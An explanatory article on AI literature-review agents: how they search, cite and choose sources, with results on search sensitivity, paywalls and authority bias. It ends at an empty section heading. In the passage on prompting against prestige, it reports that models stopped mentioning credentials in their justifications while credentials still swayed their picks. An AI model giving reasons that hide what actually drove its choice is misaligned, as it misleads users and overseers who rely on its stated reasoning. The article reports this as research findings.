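# Faithfulness and source selection in AI agents that write literature reviews

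## What literature synthesis agents do, and what it means for them to be faithful

A literature synthesis agent is an AI system that searches for sources over many steps and writes a review of them with citations. The user types a question and receives several pages of prose in which most statements have a link or a reference. Google released such an agent in December 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025. OpenAI's agent spends 5 to 30 minutes on a question, according to the company's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Both companies used the name "deep research", which is often used for commercial versions in general. Elicit, Undermind and other companies build agents for researchers, which search mainly academic papers.

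Someone who reads such a review relies on the agent to choose papers well and describe them accurately. Choosing which of the papers it found to read, rely on and cite is called source selection. An agent can fail at either task alone, by accurately describing badly chosen papers or by misdescribing well-chosen ones.

### Citing from memory and citing from documents

Every such agent contains a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The model can produce references without searching, because its training text was full of them. It writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting a likely surname, title, journal and year in sequence. The most likely sequence is usually the real reference if the paper is famous, but it may be a blend of several papers if the paper is obscure. Nothing in this process checks the result against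 a catalogue.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program first fetches text from an outside collection, and the model then writes with that text in its input. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built *OpenScholar* to do this for scientific questions. They split 45 million open-access papers into 250-word passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system picks the hundred passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds results from an academic search engine and the web. A second, slower program scores each passage against the question and sends only the best to the language model, with at most three from any one paper. The model drafts an answer with citations to the passages, writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again where a comment points to a gap, and revises. Finally, it adds citations to claims that need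 them but lack them. Because the model writes these claims before choosing a source, it may cite a passage that is on the same subject but doesn't support the claim.

Retrieval also makes it possible to prevent almost all invented references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University who writes about academic search tools, explains one method in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*. The database gives every passage a unique identifier. The model cites a passage by writing only its identifier after a sentence, and ordinary code replaces the identifier with the full reference. The code also catches any identifier that doesn't match a retrieved passage.

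The code can confirm that the source exists, but not that the passage supports the sentence. The model has to judge that, often with little more than an instruction to guide it. *SciRAG* (2025), another system for scientific questions, prompts the model to put a passage's number after a sentence when the passage provides "full support for the statement". The model is told to cite only the most relevant passage for each statement, even when several would support it. A reader who sees a single number therefore cannot tell whether the sentence has support from one study or ten.

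### One question, from plan to report

Agents differ in whether the designers or the model decides the order of the steps. OpenScholar follows a fixed order, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for success on practice tasks) to train its agent to plan a search and backtrack when a lead fails. Even so, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to systems that automate research, finds that agents are converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

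Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether drug X lowers blood pressure. Of the twelve trials of the drug, seven found that it does and five found no effect.

The agent starts by splitting up the question. *Deep Research*, a survey of these systems by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), defines a plan as a sequence of sub-goals that guides the later steps. For drug X, the sub-goals might be to find its effect compared with placebo, the right dose, its effect in older patients, and its side effects. In NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, a planner writes four to six search queries and assigns them to sections of the future report. A badly worded plan can presuppose the answer. For example, the sub-question "how much does drug X lower blood pressure?" assumes that the drug lowers it.

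Next the agent turns each sub-goal into search queries. In Zhang and colleagues' formal definition, the queries depend on the plan, the current sub-goal and the evidence collected so far, so earlier results affect later searches. If the manufacturer of drug X sells it under a second name in Japan, an agent that searches only for the first name will miss the Japanese trials.

A search gives an agent little information about each source. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) model the agent as having two tools and a stop command. The search tool returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a short extract called a snippet. The fetch tool returns the text of one page. An agent that relies on snippets without fetching the pages commits what Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. It might read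 in a snippet that drug X "reduced systolic pressure" and miss the rest of the sentence, "in men under 40".

When the agent opens a paper, it may get the full text or, if the paper is behind a paywall, only the abstract. An abstract can lead with the one outcome that improved, while the main outcome, which did not improve, appears only in a table in the full text. An agent that sees only the abstract would miss it. The agent must also decide when it has read enough. It might stop after reading four trials of drug X, all favourable, and leave another eight unread. Yu and colleagues call this premature stopping.

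A long search yields more text than a model can use well at once, so many agents take notes. Some systems divide the work among several agents. In the system that NVIDIA documents, researcher agents write notes to files, and a separate writer agent composes the report from the plan, the notes and the captured sources. Suppose a note on one trial reads "pressure fell by 9 points" but leaves out the paper's finding that pressure in the placebo group fell by 8. A writer agent working from the note alone would not know about the placebo result.

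The agent then writes the review by choosing among its notes, ordering them and connecting them. The plan for drug X calls for a section on older patients, but none of the trials the agent read enrolled any. The model may fill the gap from its training and write that older patients tolerate the drug well, as they do many similar drugs. Yu and colleagues call this synthesis hallucination.

Last, the agent attaches its citations. It can support a finding about a dose by citing a real paper on the right drug whose trial never tested that dose.

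### The open web and the scholarly index

Where the agent searches affects nearly all of these steps. At launch, OpenAI's agent browsed the public web much as a person does. In *"Deep Research" Literature tools what are they and how are they different?* (2025), Tay points out that such an agent can open preprints and open-access papers but not the full text of papers behind paywalls. Asking it to use only scholarly sources does not always work, and he had seen reports that cited library guides and librarians' blogs. In the case of drug X, the report could cite a manufacturer's press release and a randomised trial with the same kind of link.

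An agent built on a scholarly index searches a database of paper records, so every citation leads to an academic source, and software can confirm that the cited paper is in the database. Elicit, for example, advertises a search over 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. The web has no such register, and its pages move and disappear.

An index also has limits, though. For many papers it holds only a title and an abstract, and Tay notes that the database behind Undermind has gaps in its coverage of textbooks and scholarly books. A drug regulator's safety warning from last week would be on the web but not in an index of papers. The two designs are also becoming more similar. Undermind can add a web search to its academic results, and since February 2026 OpenAI has let users restrict searches to trusted sites and connect other sources of data. Tay prefers the academic tools for academic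 work, which seems right for finding trials of drug X but less clearly so for a question about drug policy.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Tay gives an example of how a citation can be faithful even when the statement it supports is false. A report states that the Earth is flat and cites "Tay 2022". The citation is faithful if Tay wrote anywhere in that document that the Earth is flat.

Faithfulness is agreement between a statement and the source it rests on, whether or not the source is right, while factuality is agreement with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes the same distinction. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of machine-written summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful. Such corrections are a problem in a literature review, because a reader who follows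 the citation finds the opposite claim, and because the model may next silently correct a source that was right.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) states the distinction formally. Let R be a reference text and c a single claim in an answer.

- The answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any c that R does not support.
- It fails on factual correctness if it contains any c that R contradicts, or any c that is specific (a date, a name, a number) and false.

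A true detail that R doesn't mention fails the first test, because R doesn't support it, but passes the second, because it doesn't contradict R. Their second test treats a contradiction of R as an error because R, in their experiments, is a short answer that the makers of a quiz dataset supplied as correct. But a cited paper can be wrong. If the paper on one of the drug X trials gives the wrong number of patients, a sentence that contradicts it may well be true.

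A reader can check whether a sentence is faithful by comparing it with the paper it cites, but checking whether drug X actually lowers blood pressure may require another trial. Evaluators usually check faithfulness one claim-citation pair at a time, where a pair is one statement in a report and one source cited for it. Scores such as citation recall and citation precision combine the verdicts on many pairs.

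The vocabulary is not settled. "Hallucination" can mean a false statement or an unfaithful one. Some researchers measure factuality against the source, which makes it the same as faithfulness. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes an unrelated use of "faithfulness" in AI research, where it means that the reasoning a model writes out reflects the process that produced its answer.

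### How a faithful report can mislead

Suppose the agent stops too early but makes none of the other errors described so far. Its report on drug X covers six of the seven favourable trials and gives the right numbers. Every claim-citation pair passes because each citation supports its sentence, and every sentence is factual because the six trials did find what the report attributes to them. The doctor concludes that the drug works and never learns of the five trials that found no effect.

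Those five trials don't necessarily cancel out the other seven, since they may have been small or used a low dose. But the doctor cannot weigh trials that the report omits. Checking the report pair by pair will not reveal them, because a study that the agent left out forms no pair. Even a sweeping sentence like "trials consistently show a reduction" would pass a check against the six papers cited for it. To notice the gap, someone has to know from another source what the search should have found.

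Counting citations can also mislead. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires a synthesis system, among other duties, to "distinguish consensus from repetition". If a report cites six papers, and four are reviews that all rely on the same trial while the other two report separate trials, its evidence comes from only three trials.

### The systematic review

Medical researchers faced the problem of selective reviewing long before agents existed, and they developed the systematic review to address it. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), the standard guideline for reporting such reviews, defines one as a review that uses "explicit, systematic methods" to bring together studies of a clearly formulated question. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), a handbook chapter from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health care,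 names bias as the main problem with ad hoc searching and selection.

The reviewers begin with a protocol, a written plan that they ideally publish before they know what the studies found. For drug X, it would specify the patients (such as adults with high blood pressure), the treatment, the comparison (placebo), the outcome (systolic pressure after twelve weeks) and the kinds of study to include. Cochrane (2024) treats inclusion criteria fixed in advance as one feature that separates a systematic review from a narrative one, in which the author picks what to discuss.

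The search aims to find every eligible study in any language, published or not, because trials with disappointing results may never reach a journal. Under PRISMA, reviewers report the full search strategy for each database and the date they last ran it, so that others can repeat the search. They also cite studies that seemed eligible but that they excluded, and explain why. If reviewers had found the five null trials of drug X, readers would see them either in the analysis or among the exclusions. At least two people select studies independently, and the reviewers then assess each study for bias using the methods set out in the protocol. These steps don't guarantee a good review. PRISMA covers what reviewers report, and Page and colleagues warn against using it to judge how well they did the work.

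Cochrane wants reviewers to make their choices, as far as possible, without regard to what the studies found, but an agent bases its next query on what it has just read. This lets it follow leads that a fixed search would miss. It also means that if the first four trials it reads are favourable, they can shape the rest of the search. People who write narrative reviews work in much the same way, and they aren't expected to follow Cochrane's rules.

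How much this matters depends on how the report is used. Tay argues that the academic agents are best for getting oriented in an unfamiliar field before reading the papers, and he treats formal evidence synthesis as a separate task. A missing trial does limited harm to someone who goes on to read the papers, because they may find it later, but a doctor who reads only the report before prescribing has no such chance. Some tools have borrowed parts of the stricter method. Elicit says its reports follow a process inspired by systematic reviews, and Tay found in early 2025 that paying users could edit the screening criteria and include or exclude papers by hand. However, users can only screen the papers that the search has found.

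## Which papers the search can reach

Search sensitivity is the share of all relevant studies that a search finds:

search sensitivity = relevant studies found ÷ all relevant studies

A search that finds nine of the twelve trials of drug X has a sensitivity of 75%. Its precision is the share of its results that are relevant. Returning every paper in a database would give perfect sensitivity but almost no precision, so neither measure is very informative alone.

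### How a trial drops out

Suppose that an agent misses all five of the trials that found no effect of drug X, each for a different reason.

One missed paper appeared in a Brazilian journal that the agent's index doesn't cover, so no query could have found it. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a similar loss when AI agents repeated a published analysis of 29 trials in advanced colorectal cancer. Seven trials were missing from the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and the agents identified the other 22.

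A keyword search returns only papers that contain the chosen words, so an agent that searches for "hypertension" can miss a trial that describes its patients as having "raised arterial tension". A semantic search, like the one in OpenScholar, compares meanings and may find the trial anyway. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) shows how much the results can depend on the query. A language model wrote database searches for 81 published medical reviews. On average, the searches found 62% of the studies in the review, but 35 searches found every study and 18 found none.

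Following citations can find a paper with unusual wording, because a reference leads to it whatever words it uses. But reviewers will still miss the paper if they then filter the results by their original search terms. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a large review of computer-science papers, followed citations from 2,736 reports and obtained details of about 40,000 further papers. Only ten matched its search terms, and one was included in the review. The review notes that it may have missed relevant studies that use different vocabulary.

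The third trial of drug X matches the query but ranks 640th, and the agent keeps only the first 500 results. The fourth makes the list but is behind a paywall, so the agent moves on to a paper it can open. The last was mainly a study of kidney disease, and the agent discards it after reading the abstract, which doesn't mention blood pressure.

### Elicit against four conventional searches

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, measured such losses for one commercial tool. In February and March 2025, they gave Elicit Pro the questions from four recent reviews, two of them from Cochrane. For each question, Elicit ranked the papers in its index, kept the top 500 and screened them against criteria matched to the original review. Lau and Golder then asked the original reviewers about any new studies Elicit had selected,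 and 11 were eligible.

| Topic of the review | Eligible studies known | Selected by Elicit | Found by the original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 58 | 16 (27.6%) | 56 (96.6%) |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 51 | 13 (25.5%) | 50 (98.0%) |
| Vasodilator drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 36 (69.2%) | 48 (92.3%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 (35.6%) | 41 (91.1%) |

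Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5%, against 94.5% for the original searches. Lau and Golder cite 90% as the minimum for a systematic review.

Before screening, Elicit was about as precise as the original searches. Its four lists of 500 papers contained 115 of the known eligible studies, a precision of just under 6%, while the original searches averaged 7.55%. Elicit's much higher average of 41.8% describes the short list left after its screening, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7.55%.

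Elicit's final lists missed 125 of the 206 eligible studies in the table. Only 15 of these were absent from Semantic Scholar, the index it searched. Another 76 were in the index but not in the top 500 results, and Elicit retrieved the remaining 34 but screened them out. Lau and Golder conclude that Elicit's search ability was a more likely cause than lack of access. We can't tell from the counts whether the queries were badly worded or the results badly ranked, because a semantic search gives a low rank to any paper that matches the query poorly.

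Conventional searches also rely on incomplete indexes. All four extra fertility trials that Elicit found were missing from MEDLINE and Embase, the two big medical databases.

### Tests of newer systems

Elicit has changed since early 2025. According to Elicit, users can now combine keyword and semantic searches and gather up to 40,000 papers. In *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Elicit's search found an average of 95.0% of the included studies across 888 Cochrane reviews.

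Part of the rise from 39.5% to 95.0% comes from differences in how the search was tested. Tang and colleagues measured the search alone, and by that measure the 2025 version would have scored about 56%, since 115 of the 206 known studies were in its top 500. They counted only studies with a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for a paper, and so left out the studies that an index is most likely to lack. As queries they used the titles of the finished reviews, which a person starting a review doesn't have. They don't report in their conference abstract how many results each search returned, and finding 95% of the studies in a list of 500 is far harder than finding them in a list of 40,000. Four of the eight authors work for Elicit and four for Pfizer. Still, 888 reviews is a much broader test than four, and the search has very probably improved a good deal. Repeating Lau and Golder's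 four searches would show how much it has improved.

General-purpose chatbots find less. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, asked three of them the questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews, using ordinary chat with web search rather than the deep research modes. They asked for individual studies and told the chatbots not to use reviews. On average, a single answer cited 63.1% of the studies in the Cochrane review for GPT-5.5, 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's score was low partly because it cited fewer than four studies per answer. The wording of the question mattered here too. The average was 42.8% when the user claimed to be a researcher and 36.1% when the user claimed to be a patient. Together, all 720 answers missed 114 of the 442 studies.

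Deep research modes don't necessarily do better. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked seven agents to find the 19 papers behind a table in a 2006 review. The table collects measurements of how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle, and many of the papers date from the 1980s. Claude Opus 4.8 found 53.7% of them on average, GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison, a specialised literature agent, found 29.5%. Opus ranged from 37% to 74% over five runs of the same prompt, so a user who ran it once could have missed most of the papers or only about a quarter of them. The test covered a single topic with old papers, and it may have been unusually hard.

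*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It compared the papers that agents found with the reference lists of 72 surveys of research on language models. In late 2025 the best agent, OpenAI's deep research running on o3, found 20.9% of the papers on those lists. Three newer models tested in 2026 found between 21% and 25%. Naming more papers helped little. Qwen3.8-Max named 171 papers per survey and found 25.1% of the target papers, while Kimi K3 named 66 and found 20.9%.

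These numbers are not sensitivities in the strict sense, because a survey, unlike a Cochrane review, doesn't include every study that meets fixed criteria. Survey writers cite the papers they think worth discussing, and other experts would cite different ones, so an agent could name a relevant paper and get no credit. Results look better when the target is small and well defined. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system that automates meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of studies), selected five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis.

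### Paywalls and open access

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that open-access papers, which anyone can read without paying, make up roughly 50 to 55% of the literature and a larger share of the references that language models produce. An agent without subscriptions can therefore open only about half of the literature. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues list this dependence on open access among the constraints of their research system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026).

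It is less clear that paywalls stop agents from finding papers. Romanov and colleagues think access may have contributed to the low scores in their test. Of the real papers the agents cited, 63% were free to read, and for Edison the share was 91%. The researchers themselves could get only 18 of the 19 papers. Poe and Dryer blamed publishers' paywalls for a "missing middle" they noticed in AI-written reviews, which cited a few classics from before the mid-1990s, a cluster of papers since 2023, and little in between. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) discusses this claim and points out that it can be tested only against a literature whose full extent is known.

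When researchers have checked AI searches against a list of known studies, paywalls have explained little about which studies were missed. In Liu and colleagues' test, 56% of the studies that at least one chatbot cited were open access, compared with 45% of those that none cited, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjustment for sample size, year and citations, open access made no detectable difference, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. In Lau and Golder's counts, 51 of the 76 indexed studies that never appeared in Elicit's top 500 were open access, so a paywall can't explain why Elicit missed those 51.

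Searches can often find paywalled papers because titles and abstracts are usually free, and scholarly indexes hold them for most papers. Semantic Scholar had records for 76 of the 91 studies that Elicit failed to retrieve. A paywall is a bigger obstacle when the agent tries to read the papers it has found.

An agent can sometimes get around a paywall. Authors often post a preprint, a free version that may differ from the published one. Some publishers license their content to AI companies, as Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, did with Microsoft in 2024. But a licence to train a model on a paper doesn't by itself let an agent open the paper and check a number. A research group can also run an agent on papers it already holds. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) presents one that runs on the group's own computers and can search its licensed articles and unpublished drafts.

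Such workarounds are easier for some people than for others. For *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 376 researchers in 76 countries. In richer countries, broadly the "Global North", 83% had access to Elsevier's journals through their institution, compared with 62% in the Global South. Nearly half of the researchers in the South often came across papers they couldn't open, compared with 27% in the North. Citation records showed that researchers in the South also cited paywalled papers at lower rates.

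An agent limited to free papers has the same handicap, and so do all the users who rely on it, including those whose libraries pay for the journals. The limit may also disadvantage authors who cannot afford the fee many journals charge for open access, because the agent can read only the abstracts of papers they publish behind a paywall instead. One professor in India complained to Ibrahim and colleagues about subscription costs and "the exorbitant cost of publishing in open access". The effect on authors is an inference from how people publish and read, and none of the tests of agents described here measured whose work the agents left out.

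### When the abstract stands in for the paper

Indexes hold far more abstracts than full texts. Ai2 Scholar QA, an open-source system that answers scientific questions, searches about 100 million abstracts but only 11.7 million full texts, according to Fischer and colleagues.

An abstract has little room for more than the main result, so it often leaves out details that determine whether two results are comparable, such as the dose or the measurement method. In Romanov and colleagues' task, a number for calcium binding was of little use without the temperature, the magnesium concentration and the form of the protein. Even with the full papers, models identified the form correctly only 81% of the time, although they got the numbers right in about 99% of cases. Abstracts alone would often have given them no information about the form.

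The agent may also assume that a paper lacks something because the abstract doesn't mention it. This probably explains some of the 34 eligible studies that Elicit retrieved and then rejected. Elicit rejected one fertility trial that the Cochrane reviewers had included, and one of its stated reasons was that the trial "doesn't explicitly report endometrial thickness, live births" and several other outcomes.

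The opposite mistake, keeping a paper that should be excluded, can be just as common. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* assessed the full text of 1,590 of the 2,861 papers that needed it and rejected 794, almost exactly half. The other 1,271 had no usable text, so the decisions based on their titles and abstracts stood. If those papers resemble the ones that were assessed, about half of them would have been rejected too.

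People can sometimes obtain full texts that a search tool lacks. For *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a 2026 review, Elicit proposed 20 papers on young people but had no full text for ten of them. A human reviewer judged six of the ten worth obtaining and read them. None of the six met all the criteria, but three were useful as related evidence.

A reader of an agent's report usually can't tell which citations rest on an abstract, because the links all look alike. One proposal is for the report to state beside each citation what the agent read: the full text, the abstract or only a search snippet. Systematic reviewers already report something similar for a review as a whole. *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, for example, reports that 44% of the full-text decisions were made without a full text. Fischer and colleagues' system comes close to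 doing this for individual claims. Its reading agent must quote a supporting sentence from the paper before it answers. In tests, about twice as many claims could be traced to a passage the model had read as when the software handed it five passages.

The doctor asking about drug X could use labels of this kind to decide which papers to open first, but the labels wouldn't show that the agent had understood the papers.

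### Estimating what every search missed

All the sensitivities so far depend on a list of relevant studies that someone else compiled, and nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. For example, Lau and Golder calculated the 94.5% sensitivity of conventional searches as a share of the studies that either search in their comparison had found, so a study that both missed doesn't lower either search's sensitivity.

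Checking whether a search finds papers one already knows is a poor test if those papers helped to shape the search. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that its search found 145 of 146 known studies. It cautions that this is not an independent estimate of sensitivity, because the reviewers had chosen their search terms with the help of studies they had previously missed. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen records that they had not selected and found no eligible studies, but this result is still compatible with up to about 6% of the unselected records being eligible.

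Capture-recapture offers a way to estimate the total without a complete list. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For literature, two searches take the place of the two catches. Say the first finds n1 relevant papers, the second finds n2, and m papers appear in both. The second search has then found a share m / n1 of the first one's papers. If it is equally good at finding the papers that the first one missed, its n2 papers are the same share of the unknown total N. So n2 / N = m / n1, and therefore:

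N = n1 × n2 / m

In Lau and Golder's breast reconstruction case, the original search found 41 eligible studies, Elicit selected 16, and 12 were in both sets. The estimated total number of eligible studies is therefore 41 × 16 / 12, or about 55. The two searches together found only 45, which suggests that both missed about ten. If the total were 55, the sensitivity of the original search would be 75% rather than 91%. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 10 would have given 66 studies, and an overlap of 14 would have given 47.

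The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two searches are independent. Most indexes cover many of the same journals, and a large, well-known trial is easy to find in any of them, so the papers that one search finds are likely to be found by the other too. This makes m too large, and since the formula divides by m, N comes out too small. In the extreme case, two tools search the same index and return the same 40 papers out of 100 relevant ones. The formula then gives N = 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, which implies that the searches missed nothing.

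The error can be large, as in Liu and colleagues' data, where the target is known to be 442 studies. Claude found 236 of them across all its answers, ChatGPT found 303, and both found 212. The formula gives 236 × 303 / 212, or about 337, which is 105 too few. If the two chatbots had searched independently, they would have shared only about 162 studies.

The estimate can also be too high, for example when one search covers mainly medical journals and the other mainly engineering journals, so that they share few papers. For two agents that use similar indexes, though, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

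Some tools estimate how complete their own results are. Undermind's search does this, according to *Eliot* (2026), a paper about another tool for exploring the literature. An estimate based on searches of a single index can at best account for what the searches missed in that index. Both the results and the estimate would leave out the trial in the Brazilian journal.

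## Which papers the agent prefers once it has found them

Suppose the agent's search finds all twelve trials of drug X. The agent still has to choose among them, and it often does so from a title, an abstract and a few catalogue details, such as the journal, the authors and the number of citations.

An agent shows authority bias if changing a paper's signs of prestige, but not its content, changes which paper the agent chooses. Researchers can detect this by altering those signs in an experiment. An agent shows popularity bias if highly cited papers make up a larger share of its citations than of the relevant literature. Researchers measure this by counting what the agent cites.

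### An experiment with swapped credentials

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, wrote 250 questions on 25 topics in computer science and paired each with ten papers. The model did not search for papers itself. It was given a card for each paper, showing the title, abstract, year, citation count and venue (the journal or conference that published it). The card also listed the authors, their institutions and their h-indices, which combine how much an author has published with how often others cite it. The model had to recommend one paper and justify the choice in two or three sentences.

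Each set of cards came in three versions. The original had the true details. The swapped version exchanged the credentials of high-prestige and low-prestige papers. One paper on sentiment analysis, for instance, went from a leading conference and 767 citations to a minor journal and 60. The inflated version gave middling papers elite venues and institutions, h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times their real citations. Titles, abstracts and card order stayed the same in all three.

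The researchers tested five small open-weight models and three commercial ones that they class as frontier models, all since replaced by newer versions. The table shows how often a model picked differently than it did with the original cards, averaged over three differently worded instructions.

| Model | Picks changed after the swap | Picks changed after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
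| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Five small open-weight models | 33.2% to 63.2% | 14.0% to 35.4% |
| All eight models | 39.2% | 21.7% |

With the true details, top-tier papers made up 52.1% of the agent's picks but only 30% of the papers it could choose from. Highly cited papers may also answer questions better, so this difference alone proves little. But after the swap, the same papers' share fell to 32.5%, close to the 30% expected from random picking, even though their titles and abstracts were unchanged.

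A pilot with three small models suggests that venue influences an agent's choice of papers most, followed by the authors' h-indices. Citation counts had less influence, and institutions almost none. The models chose among ten cards that had the same title and abstract but different credentials, and the credentials together explained only a small part of the variation in their choices.

### How much of the change is chance?

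Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so rerunning the same prompt can produce a different recommendation. Jinadu and colleagues left this randomness at its default level and report no reruns of an identical prompt. Some of the 39.2% would therefore have changed even if nobody had altered the cards. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), which studies whether agents favour items because of where they come from, handles this better by fixing the random settings and checking whether the open-weight models returned the same response again.

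The published numbers still allow a rough estimate of the swap's own effect. The runs with inflated cards contain the same randomness as the runs with swapped cards, so randomness alone should not have changed many more than the 21.7% of picks that changed after inflation. That leaves about 17.5 of the 39.2 percentage points for the swap itself.

The tiers' shares of picks give a similar estimate. Randomness moves picks in both directions, so on average each tier's share stays the same. The top tier lost 19.6 points, so the swap must have changed at least about that share of picks. Roughly half of the 39.2% is therefore good evidence of authority bias, and the other half could be bias or chance. For the three frontier models, subtracting the inflation figure from the swap figure leaves 10 to 13 points.

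The evidence from inflation is weaker. All three frontier models picked inflated papers slightly less often than chance (0.92 times the chance rate for GPT-5.4 and Claude, 0.97 for Gemini). Chance is a poor baseline, though, and it would be better to know how often the models picked the same papers before inflation. The description of the design is also inconsistent. It mentions one inflated paper among the ten, which would make the chance rate 10%, but the reported chance rate is 25.6%, which implies two or three.

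Jinadu and colleagues combined the credentials into one prestige score. After inflation, 68.2% of the changed picks went to papers with higher scores, but after the swap only 40.9% did, fewer than expected if models simply followed prestige. The researchers attribute this to the swap scrambling the credentials and scattering the picks. It may also matter that over half of the original picks were already top-tier papers, which left little room to move up. The experiment shows fairly clearly that credentials affect the choice, but less clearly that models prefer the most prestigious paper available.

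### Why instructions change the reasons more than the choices

Jinadu and colleagues also told the models to disregard prestige, once mildly and once emphatically.

| Instruction | Justifications that mention prestige | Picks changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Emphatic | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The justifications nearly stopped mentioning prestige, but the effect of prestige on the picks fell much less. A likely explanation is the wording of the prompts. Both instructions told the model what to write about in its justification, so it could comply just by not mentioning prestige. The cards still showed the credentials, which could influence the pick. The prompts also asked for the paper's number before the reasons, so a model could choose a paper first and then write an acceptable justification for it. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

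The mild instruction was also weak because it left out the venue, which had been the strongest influence in the pilot. It listed fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts as things to ignore, while the emphatic instruction included the venue too. With the mild wording, the three frontier models changed their picks more often, by 3.9 points on average, although the rise was not statistically significant for any one of them.

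Chance probably makes the gap look wider than it is, because an instruction can remove every mention of prestige but can't remove random changes. The instructions also hardly affected the inflated cards, where the rate of change went from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting doesn't help models resist inflated credentials, but it could also be because most of those changes were random.

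Someone who checks an agent's stated reasons for signs of favouritism will learn little. GPT-5.4 mentioned prestige in only 8.3% of its justifications, the lowest share of any model, yet 22.4% of its picks changed after the swap. Designers who want the model to choose based on content could hide the credentials from it until it has chosen.

### What models cite from memory

In other studies, models supply the references themselves. In one, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), the models strongly favoured highly cited papers, prestigious venues, recent work and short titles, according to a summary in Jiangen He's *Who Gets Cited?* (2026).

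*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a March 2026 audit of ten models, found large skews in the models' references across four fields, ranging from structural engineering to language technology. Between 77% and 92% of the references the audit confirmed as real were open access, depending on the model. The median confirmed reference had between 359 citations (Kimi K2.5) and 1,132 (GPT-5-nano), while the medians for the four fields are between 50 and 100.

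Neither comparison is quite fair. The prompts specified "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so a model that followed them would name highly cited papers. The audit compares the open-access shares with an overall average of 50 to 55%, but Weidener and colleagues report that open access exceeds 80% in astronomy and is below 10% in pharmacy. An agent that cites 85% open-access papers would be close to normal in astronomy and far above normal in pharmacy.

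Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a better baseline by comparing models' choices with the human author's choices for the same place in a paper. They removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 conference papers on language technology from 2025, and had six models fill each gap with a new sentence and the same number of real papers. The papers the models chose had been cited between 1.3 and 4.5 times as often as the human authors' choices, and GPT-5.1's had been cited 3.6 times as often. This ratio is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers could count only references that they matched to a database, and famous papers are the easiest to reproduce correctly from memory.

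The models also less often cited papers to disagree with them, doing so in 11% to 17% of the sentences, compared with 19% for human authors. Popularity bias was stronger in these sentences, where human authors more often cite recent and little-known work.

Studies disagree about whether models prefer older or newer papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that models cite older papers than people do, while Algaba and colleagues found a preference for recent ones. One reason may be that Liu, Chen and colleagues used only papers published after the models' training ended, so the human authors could cite new work that the models had never seen.

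In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 for 50 papers in each of four areas of AI. Their abstract reports a tendency towards papers with more citations, but their own test rejected that hypothesis. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the papers on their list of truly important work. This result depends heavily on the baseline, because they compiled that list partly by sorting papers by citation count, and almost any other selection would have fewer citations.

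All these models worked from memory, apparently including those in the ten-model audit, which used interfaces that didn't require a search. This limits how far the results apply to literature synthesis agents. A model working from memory will tend to recall famous papers, while an agent with a search tool chooses from a list that may include many obscure ones. The skew may then be smaller. In Liu, Jin and colleagues' test of chatbots with web search, only 56% of the cited studies were open access, though the fields and tasks were different.

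### The authors' gender and country

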